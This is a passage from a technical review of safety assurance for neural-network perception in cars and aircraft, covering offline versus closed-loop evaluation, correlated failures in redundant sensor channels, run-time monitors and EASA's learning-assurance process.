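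Later stages can also make an error worse. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated collision involving the driving software Apollo. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path around them, then stopped detecting them for a few frames and planned a new path as if they weren't there. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to stop.

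### Suppliers and the division of responsibility

Carmakers also have a practical reason to argue safety for the whole pipeline. They often buy a camera and its detection software as a finished unit, and the supplier may treat the training data and weights as trade secrets. The carmaker can then test the unit's output but cannot examine how the network was trained. The carmaker is responsible for the vehicle, and a pipeline-level argument lets it use evidence it can collect itself.

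*The missing link*, written by University of Waterloo researchers with the parts supplier DENSO, suggests how a supplier and a carmaker could divide the work. Its claim about the detector assumes that every other component works as designed, so the supplier could vouch for the detector's miss rates and the carmaker for the tracker, planner and brakes. If the supplier retrained the detector, only the miss rates and the figures calculated from them would need updating.

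The standards do not allow a manufacturer to rely only on evidence about the whole vehicle. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, ISO 26262 explicitly requires evidence about individual software components. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) notes that ISO 26262 also requires engineers to trace safety requirements to the hardware and software design, whereas ISO 21448 only calls traceability "desirable". ISO 21448 covers cases where a detector misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning, so the looser traceability rule applies to them.

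### Do offline scores predict driving?

If the situation and the later stages matter, a network's score on recorded data may be a poor guide to how the car drives. Researchers call such a score offline or open-loop because the network's output does not affect the next image. They have compared these scores with closed-loop driving, mostly in simulators.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images while an expert program controlled the speed. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in the CARLA driving simulator, in a town and weather absent from its training data. The correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They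 calculated this after excluding the half of the models with the largest errors, which may have lowered the figure. Two networks with the same error, 0.0066, completed 4% and 56% of their trips.

Small errors can accumulate as the car moves. A car that points one degree away from its lane at 35 km/h drifts sideways at 17 centimetres a second and is a metre off course after six seconds. If the error alternates between left and right, the car only wobbles, although the mean squared error is the same. A drifting car's camera also records the road from positions that an expert driver rarely occupies. When Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from two cameras angled to the sides, the correlation rose to 0.77.

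*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the 2018 comparison on harder routes, with 82 variants of a newer network that also controlled speed. It used CARLA's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Two error measures had each correlated at about 0.65 with completed trips in the 2018 comparison. Their correlations with the driving score were 0.22 and 0.56.

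Aich and colleagues proposed a measure that gives more weight to images on which the network is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output varied. This measure reached 0.69, but they optimised weights in its formula, so it may do less well on other networks. When they tested small real vehicles on longer routes, an ordinary average of the steering and speed errors predicted the driving score better.

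Offline tests that check for specific driving mistakes predict driving performance better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM uses recorded traffic to check whether a planned four-second path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. Bench2Drive runs 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with traffic that reacts to the car. The systems ranked in nearly the same order on both benchmarks (rank correlation 0.90). In a separate comparison of seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded reference path had no significant relationship with driving performance.

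The collision part of the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive driving score. This does not show that offline collision checks fail to predict collisions, because all eight systems had similar scores on the check, at least 97.8 out of 100, and the driving score also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision result but came fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. Testing whether the check predicts collisions would require comparing it with collision counts.

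The link between offline accuracy and driving performance is much stronger for a detector inside a pipeline. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) connected 16 detectors, one at a time, to the same tracker and planner. The detectors used lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Average precision correlated at 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation with collisions to 0.96.

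This is good evidence against dismissing model-level scores, although the study's design helped produce a close match between the scores and the collisions. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and they calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions. The offline test conditions therefore matched the driving conditions exactly, which would not be true of a test set collected in advance. A correlation helps engineers choose the better of two detectors, but it does not show that either is good enough.

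Schreier and colleagues also found that average precision predicted collisions better than metrics that score detections by their effect on the plan, which casts doubt on the idea that testers should score detections this way. The metrics they tested were simpler than the one proposed in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020), which people sided with in 79% of scenes where it disagreed with standard metrics.

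Even a strong correlation can have exceptions. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for them and found errors that scored well on perception metrics but made the planner fail.

According to *DriveE2E* (2025), traffic that reacts to the car in closed-loop simulation may behave unrealistically, while replayed traffic does not react at all. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test based on real recordings and one with reactive traffic.

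### Defects that later stages hide

Good results for the whole pipeline can hide a defect that later stages happen to correct. Suppose the manufacturer in the stopped-car example finds that its tracker keeps non-existent objects for too long, and changes it to drop an object after five missed frames instead of nine. Now ten misses can cause a crash, where before it took 14, and the same formula gives a probability of one in 305 approaches, up from one in 87,000. The detector is no worse than before, but tests of the old pipeline would rarely have revealed how much the car depended on the tracker.

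The manufacturer could repeat its system tests after every such change, which is sound practice but takes time. Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics processor to test a single detector in closed loop, compared with about four minutes to calculate the offline scores.

Road conditions can also change while the pipeline stays the same. *The missing link* acknowledges that its independence assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 is a kind the detector never recognises, the probability of a dangerous run of misses is at least one in 1,000, or 87 times the figure for uncrowded scenes. A tracker cannot compensate, because it never receives a first detection. The vehicle's overall record may still look good until such cars become common.

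### Which part to trust when conditions change

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell its car in a snowier country. Years of safe driving on dry roads do not show whether the safety margin came from the detector, the tracker or low speeds, so engineers cannot tell how much of it will remain in snow. Failures may not identify the weak part either. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* analysed Apollo's failures by hand and found that the cause was often a chain of errors in several parts.

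A detector's score on dry roads does not carry over to snow either, but engineers can test a detector separately in each condition and find out where the evidence is weak. In the stopped-car example, crowded scenes contribute 89% of the calculated risk, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them (4.5% of frames instead of 5.2%). The test set contained only 67 crowded frames, so the allowance for sampling error raised the assumed miss rate to 11%. The engineers therefore know that they need more crowded frames, which they could not have learned from a crash rate for the whole vehicle.

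### Where safety researchers stand

Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, also argues about safety at the level of the whole system, but he objects to relying on overall risk. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) proposes treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, instead of a risk to optimise. On this view, a low average crash rate would not make up for a car's repeated failure to react to one type of bus.

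The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman objects in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) that this means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall. He also asks who is responsible when a vehicle leaves the environment that its safety case covers. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he says that the safety of autonomous vehicles is "won or lost" on edge cases. Average results for a network or a vehicle give little information about these cases.

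In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann published a safety case for machine learning in automated driving that started from the component. *The missing link* describes it as high-level and makes the broader criticism that safety cases for components lack an argument connecting a network's performance to the safety of the vehicle.

The York group has one method for the learned component, AMLAS, and another for an autonomous system in its operating environment, SACE. Hodge and colleagues describe SACE, which has eight stages. An article on the University of York's website says that no assurance argument can be perfect at design time, so developers must keep monitoring performance in the field. It recommends raising the safety requirements on a learned function as the quality of the evidence improves, which means the rest of the system would have to provide more of the protection at first.

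These researchers all agree that a good test score does not make a vehicle safe. They differ more over how to organise the safety argument than over whether it needs evidence about both the system and the model.

### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model replaces most of the pipeline with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or control commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift towards such models, including in recent versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

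In a modular car, engineers can inspect the list of detected objects, their tracks and their predicted movements. A pure end-to-end model produces none of these. It has only neuron outputs, which have no agreed meaning, between the camera image and the path. Engineers can't check a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames, or count the frames in which it was missed, because the network doesn't output stop-sign detections. Codevilla and colleagues noted in 2018 that evaluating a system part by part works only if the system is modular.

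Engineers can still set requirements for the sensors, the brakes and the path, but they cannot divide the permitted failures between perception and planning. If the model steers towards a pedestrian, the path does not show whether the model failed to detect the person or misjudged the gap.

Developers can recover some of this information by training the network to report objects and lanes alongside the path, then scoring these auxiliary outputs as they would score a detector. But these outputs do not prove which objects influenced the path, because the network may report a pedestrian without using that information to choose the path, or respond to one it does not report. A more direct test is to remove a pedestrian from a simulated scene and see whether the path changes.

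Closed-loop simulation tests the driving itself. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats offline scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot show how errors accumulate or whether the car recovers from them. In the results collected by Wang and colleagues, the best model completed 71.4% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. Such a test can show that a model is not ready, but a failed route alone does not identify the cause.

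A manufacturer can also add a separate safety layer, often ordinary software that checks the planned path and overrides it if it breaks a rule, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is one set of rules for safe planning, and *MTBF Model for AVs* points out that the industry needs a comparable solution for perception. The safety layer has to know where the other vehicles are, so it needs its own perception system. Engineers can set a required miss rate for that system, which they could not do for the end-to-end model. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes a spokesperson for the robotaxi company Waymo as saying that pure end-to-end models "aren't enough" to guarantee safety at scale.

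Another kind of added software, described in Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, turns traffic laws into machine-readable rules and compares the car's actions with them. The developers say it will let engineers see exactly why a vehicle acts as it does. The comparison can show which rule the car obeyed or broke, but it does not explain how a neural network chose the path.

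Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the end-to-end driving company Wayve, propose structuring the safety case by stages of the vehicle's life instead of by component. They divide requirements, testing and operation after release into 15 activities. For each activity, developers examine six factors adapted from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the organisational environment. This gives 90 places to look for evidence and for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

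The structure makes it harder to overlook a step, but many of the claims are about how well people did the work, which does not establish how often the network fails. Chen and colleagues also replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. They must then also show that the requirements are complete and correct, which is hard when nobody can fully specify what the network must recognise.

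## Can sensor fusion, redundancy and monitors make up for an unreliable network?

If a network is not reliable enough, its manufacturer can add sensors, run a second network or install a monitor that triggers a fallback. How much these measures help depends on how often the added part still works when the network fails. Engineers sometimes estimate the benefit by multiplying failure rates, which can exaggerate it a hundredfold.

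### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, a single network takes data from several sensors and outputs one list of objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and other software merges the results. Suppose a pedestrian at dusk produces a faint outline in the camera image and only a few lidar points. Separate detectors might each miss the pedestrian because their own signal is too weak, but a network that receives both can learn that the two signals together usually indicate a person.

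Late fusion makes it easier to build a safety argument from the individual detectors, because engineers can measure how often each sensor's detector misses an object. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, point out that with early fusion, engineers can only test the whole perception system directly. An early-fusion network may also come to rely mainly on one sensor, and the others then give little protection if that sensor fails.

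With late fusion, designers must decide how many detectors have to report an object before the car reacts. The figures in the table hold if each detector misses one object in 1,000, gives a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000, and errs independently of the others.

| The car reacts if an object is reported by | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
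| Either of two | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| At least two of three | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

Accepting a detection from either sensor cuts misses a thousandfold but doubles false alarms, which cause ghost braking in an emergency braking system. Requiring both sensors to agree, as SMIRK does, prevents many false alarms, but the system then misses any pedestrian the radar misses, even if the camera detects them. A two-out-of-three vote keeps both misses and false alarms low if the sensors' errors are independent, but it needs a third sensor.

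### Splitting an integrity level

Under ISO 26262, engineers can use redundancy to lower development requirements through a procedure called ASIL decomposition. If each of two channels can meet a safety requirement alone, engineers may develop one or both to a lower level than the requirement's. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels must add up to the original one. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. A carmaker could therefore develop a camera channel and a radar channel to ASIL B each, which is much cheaper than developing one channel to ASIL D.

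The standard allows this only if the channels are sufficiently independent. Analysts have to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or software library, and for faults in one channel that could disrupt the other. If they find a dependency they cannot control, the original level still applies. The software that combines the two channels normally keeps the original level as well, because a fault there could defeat both.

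Splitting a safety requirement between two ASIL B channels does not establish any particular failure rate. The procedure covers only malfunctions, not recognition errors that both channels share. European aviation guidance is stricter about splitting levels and does not let developers lower assurance levels among the parts inside an ML constituent (the trained model with its data processing).

### The effect of a shared cause

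Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 1,000, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that defeats both detectors at once. The probability that both miss an object is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000, compared with one in a million for independent detectors. The shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the joint misses. A third detector that is vulnerable to the same cause would therefore hardly help.

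| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Two detectors can also fail together even when no single event disables both, because some conditions are hard for each of them. Suppose 1% of objects are in fog, and each detector misses 9% of objects in fog but only one in 10,000 in clear weather. Each then misses about one in 1,000 objects overall. Even if their errors are independent within each type of weather, both detectors will miss the same object in about 0.01 × 0.09² of cases, or one in 12,000. An engineer who multiplied the two overall rates would expect one in a million.

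### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and chooses the output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

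Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed fewer than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 125 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California failed all of those tests too. If their errors had been independent, the two programs would probably have had no failures in common.

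In the published counts, the average program failed about one test in 1,400, and two programs picked at random both failed about one test in 77,000. If the programs had failed independently, both would have failed only one test in 2.7 million. A second program was therefore a real improvement, but joint failures were about 36 times as common as independence would predict.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0° as well as 180°. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless, and they noted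 that their result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that critics had misdescribed it.

The question is practical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. Versions from one model might share even more mistakes than versions from different students.

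### Networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues tested the independence assumption on small neural networks that classify handwritten letters or photographs of animals and machines. They measured the correlation *ρ* between the errors of two networks, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the networks always fail together. If each network fails with a small probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about

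*ρp* + *p*²,

so the correlation plays nearly the same role as the share of common-cause failures in the table above.

The errors of two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Using separate training images, different architectures and different methods of setting the initial weights together reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.65. Almost all the reduction came from the separate images. At a correlation of 0.58, two detectors that each miss one object in 1,000 would both miss about one in 1,700, so the second detector would add very little. The networks in the experiment were wrong far more often than one time in 1,000, and the correlation might differ for more accurate ones.

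The researchers also tried to train two networks not to share errors, by penalising each for repeating the other's mistakes. With a heavy penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy on letters fell from 91% to 72%. A light penalty made the pair slightly more accurate than a pair trained without one.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. Cameras and radars differ more than two views of a digit do, so their errors may be less correlated. But there are few published measurements of how often cameras, radars and lidars miss the same objects, and without such measurements an engineer has to assume a correlation.

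Some causes of joint failure are known. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently in some isolated conditions, such as when low sun blinds a camera while the radar still measures distance. The assumption is less reasonable for faults that arise before fusion. A software fault may freeze or delay sensor data, so that the fusion module combines measurements from different moments. A calibration fault may make objects appear in the wrong place, even though each sensor seems healthy when checked alone.

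### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, bases its safety argument on separate sensor channels. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one that uses only radar and lidar. The production system combines both channels. Mobileye contrasts this with designs in which the sensors complement each other and none would be sufficient alone.

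On its safety page, Mobileye argues that separating the sensors makes the two channels more independent, so the probability that both miss a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* adds that validating the channels separately can take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions, and that engineers can also validate later updates to one channel on a smaller data set.

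Redundancy could plausibly make a strict safety target testable if the channels fail independently. Suppose the system must miss a critical object in no more than one hour in 100 million. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours of testing without a miss. With two independent channels, the miss rates multiply, so each channel may miss an object in one hour in 10,000. Showing that rate for a channel takes only about 30,000 hours without a miss.

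With a correlation of 0.01, however, both channels would miss an object in about one hour in a million, which is 100 times the target. Gottschalk and colleagues, who do not discuss Mobileye, calculated that showing a correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the saving disappears. Butler and Finelli similarly found, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. They also found that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

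Separate channels also lose the advantage of early fusion, because neither channel can use weak evidence from the other. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an object, it brakes for false alarms from both. Some objects may be hard for every sensor to detect, such as a dark tyre on a wet road at night, which gives the camera little contrast and reflects little back to the lidar or radar.

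Mobileye still has a good case that a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel will share fewer failures than two networks fed by one camera, but validating the channels separately cannot give the joint failure rate. Driving both channels over the same roads and counting the objects that both miss would reveal a strong dependence fairly soon. At a correlation of 0.25, for example, two channels that each fail in one hour in 10,000 would fail together about once in 40,000 hours. A weak dependence could go unnoticed and still invalidate a calculation that assumes the channels fail independently.

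### A simple fallback behind a complex controller

A run-time monitor does not have to do the network's job as well as the network does. It only has to recognise when the system is about to become unsafe. Engineers often place it in what they call a simplex architecture, which works as follows:

1. A complex controller, which may contain a network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if the system carried out the command.
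3. If it could, the command goes through.
4. If not, a switch hands control to the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

In this approach, known as run-time assurance, the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and should hold even if the network produces the worst possible command. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, call such monitors enforcers and describe them as small added components that evaluate whether an output is safe. NASA's *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* reports on research that applied the approach to the flight and propulsion controls of a notional electric vertical-takeoff aircraft.

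Whether a monitor works depends on its timing. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second on a heading two degrees away from the centreline. If the system takes one second to react and the aircraft brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 35 metres before stopping and drifts another 1.2 metres from the centreline. To keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, the monitor must trigger a stop by the time it is 0.3 metres off. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft drifts another 0.4 metres before stopping, so the monitor can trigger the stop as late as 1.1 metres off.

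### The taxiing experiment

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration of this kind at the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline, and it guided the steering. Boeing set the problem, and *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a Boeing network for this task, TaxiNet, which had to track the centreline to within 1.5 metres.

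Cofer's team surrounded the network with three monitors that estimate the same position by traditional methods:

- The preferred monitor uses GPS velocity to keep track of how far the aircraft has moved sideways.
- A computer-vision monitor looks for the painted centreline with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also corrects the GPS estimate.
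- An inertial monitor works from measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.

The inertial monitor can bridge only a short gap, because its position error grows with the square of time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by half a metre after 10 seconds and two metres after 20.

A contingency manager uses the selected estimate to order normal speed, a slowdown or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both are correct. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, but the system uses it only to help decide when to resume after slowing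 or stopping.

To provoke failures, the team trained the network badly. A network trained only on morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and one trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many runs or failures there were, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it does. The design's three position monitors have different weaknesses. For example, snow on the centreline could mislead the network and the computer-vision monitor at the same time, but would not affect GPS.

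Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has also demonstrated machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety in a joint project with EASA, the European aviation regulator. American regulators have not yet settled how much credit to give a monitor. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers a project that ended in September 2024 and assessed run-time assurance and contingency management, among other methods. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring.

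### How to score a monitor

A safety argument should cite the share of hazardous errors that a monitor catches in time, rather than how often the monitor is right. Suppose a detector makes 100 hazardous errors in 100,000 encounters. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but prevents no accidents. A second monitor that catches 90 of the errors and raises 1,000 false alarms is right only 99.0% of the time, but it is far more useful. If 30 of its 90 correct alarms come too late for the car to brake, it catches 60% of the hazardous errors in time. It then prevents at most 60 accidents and leaves 40 hazardous errors.

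If the fallback is to stop in a motorway lane, each of the 1,000 false alarms also creates a hazard, and engineers have to subtract the accidents these stops cause from the accidents the monitor prevents.

### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares an output with something that must be true, like SMIRK's rule that pedestrians do not fly. These checks take little computation and are easy to verify. They are better at removing false detections than at revealing missed objects, because they can only check what the detector reports.

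A system can also compare two perception models and raise an alarm when they disagree, as the Function Monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* does. The monitor detected inconsistencies between models in initial tests, but the paper reports only a qualitative evaluation and leaves quantitative tests on public roads to future work. The monitor raises no alarm if both models overlook the same pedestrian, so its value again depends on how many errors the models share.

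### Detectors of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data, in the hope that these are the inputs on which the network will fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to distinguish several reasons for failure. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. A network may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers configured the training, even though the training data included images of it. The detector has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign but little chance of flagging a sign of this last kind, because the image resembles the training data.

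In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first used simulated position and attitude data to check whether the aircraft was within the specified approach path. The second flagged images whose brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The third compared values inside the network with those it normally produces for correct detections. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of runways that did not appear in the training images. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published results.

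| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach path | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct results that the ones they accepted were only slightly more reliable than before. The monitor for unfamiliar images did barely better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random.

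The monitor was more useful on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected all of them. In moderate fog, it caught 76% of the errors but also rejected 79% of the correct results. With moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. They judged each image separately, so their figures do not measure how often a complete landing would fail.

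Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found much the same for people in everyday photographs. They measured the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a random image in which a detector misses someone than to a random image in which it finds everyone. Guessing would achieve 50%, and three established methods for detecting unfamiliar input achieved between 52.5% and 54.3%.

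Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor specifically to predict missed people. It compares signals inside the detector with the output of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and it scored 92.9%. When the monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. In images of rain, snow and fog, the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

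These results suggest that engineers should train a monitor on the detector's actual failures instead of using how unfamiliar an image is as a proxy for failure. This requires a second large network, which takes time to run and which the safety case must also cover. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector still missed about one person in six.

### When the monitor needs the same perception

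A monitor can work without relying on the network if it can measure the hazard by other means. GPS can show whether an aircraft has left its taxiway. A simple cut-off based on voltage and temperature can protect a battery from overcharging when a network misjudges its charge. Monitors can enforce a drone's permitted area or an aircraft's speed limits in a similar way. Engineers can verify these monitors and their fallbacks with conventional methods, and they need evidence about the network mainly to estimate how often the fallback will interrupt normal operation.

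To catch a missed pedestrian, though, a monitor would have to find the pedestrian itself. Dario and colleagues note that for complex visual tasks there is often no straightforward alternative to a deep neural network. Radar partly helps, since it can detect a solid object in the car's path without recognising what it is. But it may also react to harmless metal objects such as manhole covers, so designers often want the camera to confirm its detections, which makes the car depend on the network again.

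If the monitor is itself a pedestrian detector, it is a second channel under another name. Suppose the main detector and the monitor each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured for networks trained separately on the same kind of image. The share of the main detector's misses that the monitor also misses is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.60.

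The monitor detects 99% of all pedestrians but only 40% of those the main network misses. Engineers can measure the 40% figure only by examining both networks' errors on the same images.

The fallback may need perception too. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car must detect that the space is free before it swerves or pulls over. In a project on certifying machine learning, AVSI, an aerospace industry research cooperative, asked whether simplex monitors can work for every application, and under what conditions they cannot. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for keeping an aircraft on a taxiway, but nobody has yet shown how to do so for recognising every pedestrian, and safeguards around perception have failed in real crashes.

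## Why do aviation authorities demand evidence about the learned component itself?

Aviation authorities ask for evidence about a trained network because their usual risk calculation has no figure for software. Engineers assessing an aircraft system estimate how often its sensors and computers will break down, but not how often its programs will give a wrong answer. In the second issue of its machine-learning guidance, the *Concept Paper* (March 2024), the European regulator EASA reasons that only hardware fails at random. Software errors come from mistakes in development, and EASA considers dangerous mistakes unlikely enough to leave out of the calculation when developers follow a recognised method.

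The usual calculation of a system's failure rate counts only hardware failures, so it could omit the largest cause of failure in a system that uses a neural network. Suppose a system that guides an aircraft towards the runway is allowed to fail at most once in 100,000 flight hours. Its camera breaks down once in 250,000 hours and its computer once in a million, so the hardware fails about once in 200,000 hours and the system passes. If a network running on that computer gets the runway's position wrong once in 10,000 hours, the system fails about once in 9,500 hours, more than ten times the permitted rate.

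An authority can fill this gap with a development method it trusts for neural networks or with a failure rate it trusts, and EASA asks for both.

### The ML constituent

Aviation has traditionally had one set of standards for the system and another for its items, which are single pieces of software or hardware. EASA adds a level between the two, which it calls the AI/ML constituent. A constituent consists of at least one item that contains a trained model, plus the ordinary items that prepare the model's input and process its output. In the runway system, it would include the code that resizes the camera image, the network, and the code that turns the network's output into a position. Developers still build the ordinary items to the existing standards.

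The grouping resembles the "AI system" layer of ISO/PAS 8800 and is practical for the same reason. A network's error rate depends on how the surrounding code prepares its images, so an error rate measured without that code would apply to a configuration that no aircraft uses.

The safety assessment also gets its failure probabilities from the constituent. The runway constituent can miss a runway, report one that isn't there, or put the real one in the wrong place. EASA expects developers to choose metrics that let them estimate the probability of each failure that matters to safety. An overall accuracy score would not be enough, because a pilot can respond to a missing runway but may not notice one placed 30 metres too far to the left.

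### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls its development method learning assurance. It means the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence in two things: that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the constituent meets its requirements, copes with new data and is robust. The conventional method follows a single V, whereas learning assurance has two side by side, which form a W. The first produces a trained model, and the second puts that model into the aircraft. For the runway constituent, the work would run as follows:

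1. The developers write a plan that covers every objective and explains how the learning work connects with ordinary development.
2. Engineers pass the system's requirements down to the constituent and define its operational design domain. If the system must work in visibility above three kilometres, they add conditions that affect the camera, such as image brightness and blur from vibration.
3. The team sets requirements for the data, including its origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling. It then collects the images, divides them into separate sets for training, validation and testing, and checks them for gaps and wrong labels.
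4. Developers design and train the model. They keep records that link the final version to its data and training run.
5. Testers measure the trained model's performance and robustness on independent data. They also have to give a numerical limit on how much worse it may do on new data. This completes the first V.
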